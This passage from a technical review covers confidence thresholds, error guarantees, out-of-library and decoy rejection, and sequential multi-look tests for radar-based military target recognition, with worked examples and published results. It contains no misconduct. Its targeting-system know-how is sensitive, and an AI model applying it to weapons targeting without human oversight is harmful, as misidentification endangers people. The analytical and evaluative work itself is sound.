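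A simple confidence score can perform as well as a more elaborate one, or better. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that the highest softmax output and Monte Carlo dropout gave almost identical risk-coverage curves on two sets of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the error at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on networks of three sizes. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence, made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the gap, because the curve depends only on how the scores rank the objects. A correction that raises or lowers all the scores without reordering them leaves the same objects above the threshold at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can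 reorder a few objects when there are more than two classes. More accurate probabilities still matter to a programme that sets its threshold from costs.

A learned score can let a system label many more inputs at the same target error rate. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores on a classifier that assigns sleep stages to 30-second stretches of brain recordings, aiming for 5% error among the labels given. The classifier's highest softmax output allowed the system to label 31.5% of the recordings. A score trained to predict the classifier's errors, using a second model that worked from different features of the same signal, raised this to 48.8%, and further tuning raised it to 50.4%. With the same number of stretches labelled from each sleeper, 20,639 in total, there were 1,467 errors under the softmax score and 867 under the learned one. The classifier's labels were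 identical throughout, so the whole gain came from choosing better among them. The data came from only 20 people, so the exact percentages may not hold even for other sleepers.

Jiang and colleagues found the margin more useful than the top score for a tool that ranks possible causes of rare diseases. The top score gave no workable threshold, but the margin selected a tenth of cases in which the tool was right 29% of the time, compared with 13% overall. The margin removes anything that shifts all the scores for a case together, such as the amount of evidence available. That shared shift can also indicate that the right answer is missing from the list, so the margin may be a poor guide to out-of-library objects. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the scores alone, without the true answers, cannot show whether the margin or the top score will work better. A programme therefore has to compare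 the two using data from its own sensors on objects of known identity.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

An error rate measured on held-out objects can be low by luck. In the sleep study, one score's threshold met the 5% target on the subjects used to set it but had a 5.2% error rate on new ones. Choosing from many candidate thresholds makes this problem worse, because the one that looks best is more likely than the others to have met the target by luck. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that the chance of missing the target grows with the number of candidates under this naive method.

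Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for both kinds of luck. The user supplies held-out objects, a maximum error rate and an acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 objects, a 5% maximum error rate and a 5% probability of failure, the algorithm searches for the threshold by repeated halving in 10 steps (log₂ 1,000, rounded up). It gives each step a tenth of the failure probability, or 0.5%.

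At each step it labels the objects above the current threshold and counts the errors. It then finds the true error rate b at which so few errors would occur only 0.5% of the time. For e errors among n labelled objects, b is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.005,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects from n. If b is below 5%, the next step labels more objects, and otherwise it labels fewer. The first four steps might go like this.

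| Objects labelled | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound b | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.2% | Label more |
| 750 | 27 | 3.6% | 5.7% | Label fewer |
| 625 | 16 | 2.6% | 4.7% | Label more |
| 688 | 21 | 3.1% | 5.2% | Label fewer |

The search will settle between 625 and 688 objects. An observed error of 3.1% is too high to support a 5% guarantee with this much data. Splitting the failure probability across thresholds also increases the number of test objects needed. Showing that the error is below 1% takes about 300 error-free objects at a fixed threshold, but about 530 if the algorithm may try ten thresholds.

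The 2017 paper reports a guarantee of at most 1% error at 78% coverage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 0.1% probability that the guarantee fails. The error on about 5,000 separate test images was 0.92%. However, the reported bound of 0.99% is tighter than the formula allows. The published rates correspond to 31 errors among 3,911 labelled images in the half used to set the threshold, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A 1% guarantee would have required no more than about 17 errors. The method is sound, but a buyer who receives such a certificate should ask for the counts and recalculate the bound.

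*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the guarantee from error counts to any bounded loss, so fratricide could count as 1 and a missed threat as 0.2. The paper distinguishes two limits that a contract could easily confuse. One applies to the total loss divided by the number of all objects, including those the system leaves unlabelled, and the other applies to the average loss per labelled object. If the limit is 5% and the system labels 100 of 1,000 objects, the first permits 50 errors, so half the labels could be wrong, while the second permits about 5.

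Their method computes an "e-value" for each new object from its score and the held-out data. An e-value E is a non-negative number constructed so that L × E averages at most 1, where L is the object's unknown cost. For the total-cost limit α, the system labels an object only if E is at least 1/α. Every labelled object then has αE ≥ 1, so its cost L is at most α × L × E, which averages at most α. Unlike the 2017 guarantee, this one limits the average cost over many repetitions of the whole procedure and does not ensure that any one deployment will probably stay below the limit.

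A system can easily meet both guarantees by labelling almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore presents a method that jointly certifies a maximum error among the labels, a minimum share of objects labelled, and a lower bound on the system's net value after subtracting a penalty for the objects it withholds. Developers need three separate datasets, one to train the classifier, one to choose candidate thresholds, and one for certification, which they can use only once. If no candidate meets the requirements, the algorithm returns "INFEASIBLE".

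With 35 candidate settings, a minimum coverage of 40% and a 5% probability of failure, the joint certificate needs about 800 certification objects to run. Certifying a 5% error limit would take almost 1,200, even for a system that labelled half the objects without a mistake. On one of the three image collections that Yu and Liu tested, a simpler method that checks each setting separately did better.

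All these guarantees assume that future objects resemble the held-out ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv, like Yu and Liu, require all held-out and future objects to be independent draws from the same source. Bai and Jin require only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the held-out and future objects together would not change the probabilities, and they offer an extension for some known changes in the mix of inputs. A new theatre or season can break the assumption, and so can counting thirty video frames of one parked tank as thirty objects, when they are closer to one. Song and colleagues avoided the equivalent mistake with sleep recordings by testing each person with a model fitted and selected without any of that person's recordings.

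### Why the area under the curve makes a poor requirement

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective error over all coverages. Lower is better, and for the twenty objects it is 14.5%. The error in row 4 contributes 8.8 of those points because it counts in every cut that labels four or more objects, including those that label only four or five.

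Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the same distortion in real data. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one score above another that had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking. A handful of confident errors, some on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, outweighed hundreds of others. The researchers propose dividing the errors at each cut by all the objects, instead of only those the system labelled. This change altered the top three of 13 scores on five of six data sets.

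Better weighting does not solve the buyer's problem, because a deployed system operates at one threshold. Suppose a second classifier also gets 15 of the 20 objects right but has its errors at ranks 10, 11, 18, 19 and 20. Its AURC is 8.7%, much better than the first classifier's 14.5%, and it also scores better on the alternative measure. But at 55% coverage it makes two errors in eleven labels, while the first classifier makes one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar reversal in one experiment, where a method that was better at 50–70% coverage was worse at 80%.

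The area also leaves out how serious each error is. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that systems with the same AURC can differ once this is taken into account. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that pooling the predictions from several test rounds can give a noticeably different area from averaging the rounds. The coverage at a stated error limit is more useful to a buyer, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports it alongside the area.

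### What a stricter threshold does to rare classes

In the table, raising the threshold from zero to 0.8 improves accuracy among the labelled objects from 75% to 91%, and among labelled tanks and trucks from 81% to 100%. At a threshold of zero, the system labels two of the four launchers correctly. At 0.8 it labels only one launcher, and does so incorrectly, because that launcher looks like an ordinary truck and gets a confident "truck" label, while the recognisable launchers score below 0.8.

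Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*) found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each task, a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. For example, most patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. The researchers measured accuracy for each combination of label and clue.

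Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the systems declined to label more examples, but the worst-performing group often did not benefit. In a set of celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell. In a language task, labelling only half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

Their explanation uses the margin distribution. The margin here is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the predicted label is right and negative if it is wrong, not the gap between the top two outputs. A threshold removes the predictions nearest zero and leaves the two tails. If the distribution is a bell curve, the right tail is larger for a group whose predicted labels are mostly right, and the left tail is larger for a group whose predicted labels are mostly wrong. For example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of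 +1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. With the same standard deviation and a mean of −0.5, that threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

The effect of withholding labels on a class therefore depends largely on how well the classifier does on that class at full coverage. When Jones and colleagues retrained their networks to have similar accuracy across groups, withholding labels helped every group. This training requires a record of which group each example belongs to. A target recognition programme has the vehicle types for its training data, but it may not have recorded, for example, that all its launchers were photographed from the side. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most evaluations check only broad groups and miss smaller ones within them.

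Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class, but this helps less than one might expect here, because the threshold depends on the label the system gives. A launcher mislabelled "truck" has to pass the truck threshold. Raising that threshold would withhold some of these wrong labels, but also many correct truck labels.

The p/c limit also applies to each class separately. Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models that ranked the correct diagnosis first for around 40% of patients with less rare diseases, but for at most 4.6% of those with the rarest. Even if such a model answered only a tenth of the rarest cases, and that tenth included every case it gets right, fewer than half of its answers would be correct.

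A guarantee on overall error does not limit the error on a rare class. If launchers make up 3% of the objects the system labels, it can mislabel every one of them and still meet a 5% error limit. To show with 95% confidence that the error on labelled launchers is below 5%, testers need to fix the threshold in advance and then see the system label at least 59 launchers, all correctly.

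## Rejecting ambiguous objects and rejecting unfamiliar ones

A threshold on the best score works well for rejecting an object that resembles two types in the library, because the probability is split between them and neither scores high. An object that resembles no type in the library can still score high, because class probabilities add up to 1 over the types the classifier knows. A high score therefore means only that the object fits one known type better than the others.

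Suppose a classifier is trained only on tanks and trucks, and the sensor picks up a bus. Perhaps one tank image in a billion looks like this one, and one truck image in a hundred billion. If tanks and trucks are equally common, the classifier divides 10⁻⁹ by the sum of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ and reports a 0.99 probability that the bus is a tank. The bus fits both types extremely badly, but the division removes that information, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the label.

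Neural networks make similar mistakes. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). Some classifiers even give unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones (*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, 2023). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), treats ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection as separate types with separate causes.

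### Two types with similar scores

In *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, a US Air Force dissertation, Turnbaugh (2009) labels an object only if the gap between its two best scores is large enough. The required gap is a chosen percentage of the range between that object's highest and lowest scores. In Turnbaugh's example, an object's scores for eight types are 0.48, 0.42, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The range is 0.47 and the gap between the best two is 0.06. At a setting of 10%, the required gap is 0.047, so the system declares the first type. At 20%, it is 0.094, so the system withholds the label.

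This rule uses each object's own scores and needs no probabilities, which are hard to estimate. However, the gap it requires also depends on the worst match in the library. Suppose the scores are distances, with the best two types at 10 and 12.5 and the furthest at 30. If the required gap is 10% of the range from nearest to furthest, it is 2, and the system declares the nearest type. If someone then adds a very different vehicle at a distance of 60, the required gap becomes 5 and the system withholds the label, although the object is no more ambiguous than before.

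Mark Friend's earlier dissertation, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, uses entropy instead. The system computes the entropy of the probabilities for each training object and sets the limit for each type at a chosen percentile of these values. It withholds a label when a new object's entropy exceeds the limit for its most probable type. Friend and Bauer later developed the approach in a journal article, *An Entropy-based Scheme for Automatic Target Recognition* (2010). Friend's other rule uses the Kullback-Leibler distance to measure how far the probabilities are from complete certainty. As Turnbaugh describes it, this distance reduces to minus the logarithm of the highest probability, so it ranks objects by certainty exactly as the highest probability does. With a limit for each type, the rule is in effect the class-threshold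 method that Fumera and colleagues proposed.

Turnbaugh tested the gap rule on radar data from ten types of military vehicle. The classifier used range profiles, which record the strength of the radar echo at successive distances along the line of sight. The most accurate version used a 3% gap, the strictest of the four settings Turnbaugh tried. It labelled 58% of the profiles and got 91% of those right. Another version, which combined the two radar channels differently, labelled 99% and got 75% right. The search maximised accuracy among the labelled profiles and set no minimum declaration rate, so withholding more labels carried no penalty. The classifier withheld labels from about two thirds of one vehicle's profiles and under a quarter of another's.

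None of these rules measures whether an object belongs in the library. A rule by Albrecht, which Turnbaugh describes, adds up the second to sixth highest probabilities and treats a large total as a sign that the object is not in the library. For the eight scores above, the total is 0.50, so the rule would probably reject an object that closely resembles two known types, but it would accept the bus, which has a probability of 0.99 for one type.

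### Measuring the distance from the library

A novelty test has to compare the object with the training data directly. Friend's uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts how far the object's measurements are from a type's average, relative to how much that type normally varies. For measurements x, average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

r² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose tanks in the library have an average length of 7 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and an average brightness of 30 with a standard deviation of 5. If the two measurements vary independently, an object 8 m long with average brightness is five standard deviations from the mean and has a squared distance of 25. An object 7 m long with a brightness of 40 has a squared distance of only 4.

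To set the limits, Friend runs the training objects through the classifier and keeps the ones it labels correctly. The limit for each type is the largest squared distance among its correctly labelled objects. The system finds the nearest type for a new object and rejects the object as out of library if its distance exceeds that type's limit. One odd tank in the training data can widen the limit for tanks for all later objects.

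Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, instead mapped the parts of the measurement space that contain no library objects and trained a network to recognise them as unfamiliar. According to Turnbaugh, this worked on artificial data but did poorly on the radar profiles, because the out-of-library vehicles had measurements in the same regions as the library vehicles.

Turnbaugh used a separate detector for each library type, split into 24 windows of viewing angle. Each detector learned to tell its own type from the other nine, which stood in for unknown objects. A classifier first picks the best-matching type, and that type's detector then accepts or rejects the object. A rejection overrides every other label, including a non-declaration. Turnbaugh calls the method blind because the detectors use only library data, whereas some other methods use information about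 the test objects.

Turnbaugh tested two kinds of detector on 360 profiles of each library type and 1,800 profiles of five vehicles outside the library, including the BMP-1 and the BTR-70. Turnbaugh reports overall accuracies of 70% and 81% and calls the results very favourable, but a detector that rejected everything would have scored 83%, because five sixths of the test cases were out-of-library profiles. The first detector accepted only 525 of the 3,600 library profiles (15%), and the second only 322 (9%).

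The complete system did much better in its own test. The next table compares it with Friend's method under usual and extended conditions. Under the usual conditions, the radar looked down at 6° to 8° in both training and testing. Under extended conditions, the test data were taken at 10°. Each cell gives the figure for usual conditions, then an arrow, then the figure for extended conditions. The Friend rows average the two radar channels, and the Turnbaugh rows combine them with a small neural network.

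| System | Profiles per object | Accuracy on hostile vehicles | Out-of-library objects rejected | Declaration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 2 | 92% → 85% | 40% → 29% | 99% → 56% |
| Friend | 10 | 93% → 93% | 50% → 36% | 98% → 68% |
| Turnbaugh | 1 | 95% → 86% | 66% → 53% | 56% → 55% |
| Turnbaugh | 2 | 96% → 94% | 70% → 59% | 56% → 57% |
| Turnbaugh | 10 | 100% → 100% | 95% → 88% | 72% → 71% |

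When the radar's angle changed by two to four degrees, the systems rejected a smaller share of unfamiliar vehicles in every row of the table. With one profile, Turnbaugh's system missed almost half of the unfamiliar vehicles, up from a third, while its declaration rate barely changed. The declaration rate of Friend's system fell sharply, so a user would at least have noticed a change.

The 56% declaration rate is hard to reconcile with the separate test, in which the detector rejected 91% of library profiles, unless the rate covers only the objects that the detector lets through. Turnbaugh also calculates the accuracy for each type after removing every object that the system rejected or left undeclared, so wrongly rejecting a tank as unfamiliar does not lower the accuracy. Readers therefore cannot work out from these tables how many tanks the system would find.

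### Known vehicles at unfamiliar angles

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested larger changes of angle on images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many pulses from a moving aircraft into a picture. Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at one angle and on 30 of them at a second angle, then tested the networks at the second angle. This imitates a reference library with a few gaps.

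The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, it labelled 69% of the images of the 30 types correctly, but only 9% of the images of the ten, and it assigned 90% of the images of the ten to one of the 30. Accuracy on the ten was higher, at 22%, when no type had training images at 60°. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the appearance of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. The effect was small when the angles were 15° apart, with accuracy on the types trained at only one angle falling from 71% to 69%.

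Shaya concludes that a gap in the library leads to a confident wrong label instead of an "unknown". The wrong labels are well documented, but the experiment did not measure confidence, and the network could not withhold a label. A margin or distance rule might have caught some of the errors.

Shaya also suggests a check that needs no new network. A system usually knows the angle of its own radar, so it can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type and defer to an analyst when the difference is large. The data came in steps of 15°, which is too coarse to show how small the limit should be, and Turnbaugh's results suggest that a few degrees can matter.

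The network may also have learned to rely on the background. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, Shaya's network still identified 63% of the test images, compared with 2.5% by chance. On ground that was not in its training images, its accuracy was 23% with the full image and 31% with only the vehicle visible. A novelty score that uses such a network's features may partly measure whether the ground is familiar. The system could then accept an unknown vehicle on familiar ground or reject a known vehicle on new ground.

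### Coarser images and the Lincoln Laboratory tests

Image quality affects novelty rejection before it affects the declaration rate. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a classifier that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built for a system meant to cut an imagery team from seven analysts to two. The classifier stored 72 templates for each of ten vehicle types, and each template was an average radar image covering 5° of viewing angle. It measured the mean squared error between a new image and every template, and returned "unknown" when no type matched well enough.

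The researchers tested it on different individual vehicles of three library types, the BMP2, M2 and T72. As confusers, they added two American vehicles from outside the library, the HMMWV light utility vehicle and the M35 truck. Recalculating their confusion matrices separately for library vehicles and confusers gives the results below. "Sharpened" means that the researchers first applied superresolution, which roughly doubles the detail in an image.

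| Resolution | Library images labelled | Correct among those | Confuser images rejected (of 499) | HMMWV images given a target label (of 244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m, sharpened | 1,489 of 1,526 (98%) | 1,483 (99.6%) | 471 | 21 |
| 0.3 m | 1,472 of 1,527 (96%) | 1,468 (99.7%) | 438 | 57 |
| 0.5 m | 1,478 of 1,528 (97%) | 1,402 (95%) | 303 | 183 |
| 1.0 m, sharpened | 1,423 of 1,528 (93%) | 1,166 (82%) | 323 | 151 |
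| 1.0 m | 1,444 of 1,528 (95%) | 724 (50%) | 197 | 222 |

As the unsharpened images coarsened from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, the classifier kept labelling about 95% of the library vehicles, but half of those labels became wrong. The blurred images still matched some template well enough, though often the wrong one. In the field nobody knows which objects belong to the library, so an operator sees only the declaration rate over all objects. That rate rose from 76% to 83% to 86% because the classifier rejected fewer confusers, and an operator could easily have mistaken the rise for an improvement.

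At 0.5 m resolution, accuracy on labelled library vehicles was still 95%, but the classifier gave a target label to three quarters of the HMMWV images. It labelled 115 of the 244 as the M113, a tracked personnel carrier. It rejected 95% of the images of the M35 truck at the same resolution. The rejection rate for confusers therefore depends heavily on which confusers the testers choose, so a requirement has to name them.

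The classifier also rejected as unknown some images of vehicle types in its library. At 0.3 m, 39 of the 55 such images showed a T72 tank with fuel drums on its rear, which the T72 in the training data lacked. Loosening the limit would recover some of these images but would also let the classifier accept more HMMWVs. All 18 vehicles in the collection stood in the same array at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, so the results do not show how the classifier would behave on other ground.

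### Open-set methods since 2024

The wider problem, called open-set recognition in machine learning, is that objects of unknown classes may appear after training. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft detection in radar images, traces the field from classifiers with a built-in rejection region to OpenMax, the first deep-learning method, which adds an "unknown" output to a neural network. Some later methods generate artificial unknown objects for training or measure an object's distance from a typical example of each class. Others compress and reconstruct the image, and treat the object as unknown if the reconstruction is poor. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that earlier radar methods ignore the particular characteristics of radar targets, which limits how well they generalise.

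Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained networks on ten target types and three types of known confuser, using a loss function that gives targets large internal feature values and confusers small ones. Most of the training images were simulated because real radar images are expensive to collect. A new image counts as a confuser if its feature magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared feature values) falls below a threshold. They then tested the networks on vehicles left out of training.

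They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen target looks more familiar than a randomly chosen confuser. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy with confusers as an extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, simulated images only | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| One network, plus 250 real images | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
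| Average of 25 networks, plus 250 real images | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

A second network that learned how to weight the 25 raised the last figure to 76%. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, the system still got about a quarter of the images wrong once it had to handle confusers. An invented example shows why. If the scores of targets and confusers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a threshold rejecting 5% of the targets lets through about 25% of the confusers. A buyer should ask for those two error rates instead of the AUROC.

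Work on optical images has also moved towards trained detectors. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, found that two such detectors identified unfamiliar images better than OpenMax in a classifier that separates ships from clutter in satellite pictures. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) describes a test with seven known classes (including aeroplanes, ships and bridges) and three unknown ones (storage tanks, tennis courts and vehicles). The system must find the unknown objects and later learn their classes without forgetting the old ones. Telling a tennis court from a ship is far easier than telling a BMP-1 from a BMP-2, so a good result on this test is weak evidence of performance on the harder military cases.

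Li and colleagues doubt that improvements of this kind can solve the problem. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

They found that in larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features differed between sets of unfamiliar images, and those that helped with one set made others harder to detect. They argue that training on examples of unfamiliar objects does not remove the underlying fault either. Flynn and colleagues showed that such training can still help in practice, but their unfamiliar vehicles came from the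 same pool of data as the known confusers, so a programme cannot assume the same gain on very different vehicles.

### Using both tests together

If ambiguity and novelty need different measurements, a system has to combine them. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best way to do so, extending a result from *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023). Their goal is to minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted library objects and the share of unfamiliar objects accepted, while accepting at least a share t of the library objects. The best rule withholds a label when

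s(x) = r(x) + [α × t / (1 − α)] × g(x)

exceeds a threshold. Here r(x) is the expected cost of the label if the object does belong to the library, and g(x) is how many times likelier the image is to come from an unfamiliar object than from a library one. The weight α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much accepting unfamiliar objects matters.

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9. Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.5.

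| Object | r | g | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Label |
| Tank or personnel carrier, 0.48 against 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.61 | Withhold |
| Bus, with 0.99 for "tank" | 0.01 | 2 | 1.81 | Withhold |

A threshold on r alone would accept the bus, and a threshold on g alone would accept the second object. Franc and colleagues prove that rules using either score alone are generally worse than the combination. But the combined score does not show why the system withheld a label, so an operator who wants to send ambiguous objects back to the sensor and unfamiliar ones to an analyst also needs r and g separately.

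Their second result is that, without assumptions about the data, no method that learns only from library objects is guaranteed to come close to the best rule, however many of those objects it has. This applies to Friend's and Turnbaugh's blind detectors. Friend's distance limits, for example, work only if unfamiliar vehicles have measurements outside the normal range of library vehicles, and in Turnbaugh's data many did not.

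Franc and colleagues avoid the limit by adding unlabelled images from actual use, which contain a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar objects. A second network learns to distinguish this mixture from the library sample, which gives an estimate of g. In their experiments on ordinary photographs, this method outperformed the existing ones. For a reconnaissance drone, the mixture could come from recordings of earlier flights, but it would cover only the places and seasons in which the drone had flown.

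Even a good estimate of g does not give the probability that a labelled object is a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories slides on an older radar recognition system, the system's confidence values cannot be correct unless the ratio of targets to confusers is known. The same base-rate effect makes a "tank" label less trustworthy in a district with few tanks.

### Decoys

A decoy is designed to look like a particular vehicle, whereas a confuser such as the HMMWV resembles a target by accident. A good decoy scores high for one vehicle type and low for all the others, so an ambiguity rule does not reject it. Its measurements are also close to that type's average, so a distance limit does not reject it either. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment gave similar results, although their resemblance to cats was accidental.

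A trained detector can distinguish a decoy from the real vehicle only if the sensor records some difference between them and the network has learned to use it. Training on known decoys, as Flynn and colleagues did with known confusers, may teach a network to recognise those designs, but gives no assurance that it will recognise a new one.

If the sensor records no difference between a real vehicle and a decoy, the image provides no evidence about which it is. The probability that the object is real is then the share of real vehicles among all objects that look the same. In an area with 10 missile launchers and 30 perfect decoys, that probability is 25%, even if the classifier reports 0.99. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because launchers and decoys receive the same scores, so the system withholds labels from both at the same rate.

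An analyst who looks at the same image is no better able to tell a decoy from a real vehicle. Other evidence may help, such as data from a different kind of sensor or a report that the vehicle has moved under its own power. The share of decoys depends on how many the other side puts out and where, so a figure from a test range, or from the same district a month earlier, may be badly wrong.

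## Taking another look before asking a person

A system that withholds a label can send the object to an analyst at once, or it can collect more data first, for example by switching the radar to a finer mode. The radar system that Novak and colleagues describe could do both. It searched wide areas at 1.0 m resolution, and an analyst who wanted more detail could have the radar take another image at 0.3 m, where the classifier was far more accurate.

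### Wald's sequential test

The best-known rule for deciding when to stop looking is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each look, the system works out how many times likelier the data would be if the object were hostile than if it were harmless. It multiplies the ratios from all the looks so far and compares the product with two thresholds,

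A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α),

where α is the acceptable share of harmless vehicles labelled hostile and β is the acceptable share of hostile vehicles labelled non-hostile. The system declares "hostile" when the product reaches A, declares "non-hostile" when it falls to B, and otherwise looks again. With α at 1% and β at 5%, A is 95 and B is about 0.05.

Any series of looks that ends at the upper threshold is at least 95 times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a harmless one, so at most 1 in 95 harmless vehicles can end there, even if every hostile vehicle does. The same reasoning limits how many threats are missed at the lower threshold. Koch, Haschke and Malone (2004) point out in *Markov Sequential Pattern Recognition* that the formulas are approximate because the product almost never lands exactly on a threshold.

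Suppose each look returns "hostile" or "non-hostile" and is right five times in six, whether or not the vehicle is hostile. A "hostile" result multiplies the product by 5, and a "non-hostile" result divides it by 5.

| Results so far | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | Look again |
| Hostile, hostile | 25 | Look again |
| Hostile, hostile, hostile | 125 | Declare "hostile" |
| Hostile, non-hostile, hostile | 5 | Look again |
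| Non-hostile, non-hostile | 0.04 | Declare "non-hostile" |

If the looks are independent, this test labels 0.8% of harmless vehicles hostile and 4% of hostile vehicles non-hostile, so it meets both targets. It takes an average of 4.2 looks at a hostile vehicle and 2.9 at a harmless one. A test with a fixed number of looks would need eight to meet the same targets. Wald's test needs fewer because it stops early on easy cases.

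A sensor cannot keep looking indefinitely, so a programme has to limit the number of looks, after which the system defers the object to an analyst. In the example, the system would defer 39% of hostile vehicles and 30% of harmless ones with a limit of three looks, and 14% and 11% with a limit of five.

The error targets are set separately for hostile and non-hostile vehicles, so the share of vehicles that are hostile still affects how often a "hostile" label is right. If one vehicle in ten is hostile, about 93% of the test's "hostile" labels would be right. To raise that to 99%, a user needs the likelihood ratio of 891 worked out earlier, which means "hostile" results must outnumber "non-hostile" ones by five instead of three.

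The test also compares only the possibilities it is given. The bus in the earlier example was 100 times as likely to be a tank as a truck, so a test between those two types would classify it as a tank after one look. Koch and colleagues, who worked on recognising vehicles by sound, deal with this by measuring how well each sound fits one target type and testing that type against a worst-case non-target.

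### Repeated looks in a radar recogniser

In *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, Ressler, Williams and colleagues applied a similar rule to a US Air Force program for recognising moving vehicles from radar range profiles. After each profile, the system updates the probability of every type in its library and of an extra "unknown" type. If one type passes the threshold, the system declares it. If "unknown" passes, the system rejects the vehicle. If neither happens, the system has the radar take another profile. The probability of "unknown" rises when a profile fits even its best-matching template much worse than is usual for that template. Ressler and colleagues call this method ad hoc, because nobody knows in advance what other vehicles will be on the road.

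The experiment used nine types of military vehicle, each removed from the library in turn to act as the unknown. The threshold was set so that the system labelled 90% of the known vehicles. After ten looks, the system wrongly gave a library label to 32% of the unknown vehicles when it averaged the match scores, but to only 8% when it updated the probabilities. With three looks or fewer, averaging was better at high declaration rates, because converting scores to probabilities added noise that only further looks could smooth out. Results improved slightly more when the system could stop as soon as it was sure, instead of after a fixed number of looks.

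These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers computed the profiles from images of stationary vehicles, and took the templates and test profiles from separate radar passes over the same vehicles. A moving vehicle's turning wheels and shaking body change its profile.

Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, used a hidden Markov model, which treats the looks as a sequence. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings satisfied the user's limits, compared with 1% for a template-based classifier. This suggests that the sequence model would tolerate a badly chosen threshold better, though the percentages don't measure accuracy.

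### Looks that repeat the same mistake

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors in the looks are independent. A second image taken from the same angle a few seconds later shows the same branch across the same turret. If the classifier makes the same mistake on both images, the system becomes more confident even though the second image added no new information.

The next table uses the same sensor and thresholds as before, but some looks simply repeat the previous result.

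| Share of looks that repeat the previous result | Harmless vehicles labelled hostile | Hostile vehicles labelled non-hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 4% |
| Half | 8% | 15% |
| All | 17% | 17% |

In the last row, the system takes three looks and reports odds of 125 to 1, but the three looks provide only as much evidence as one, which supports odds of 5 to 1.

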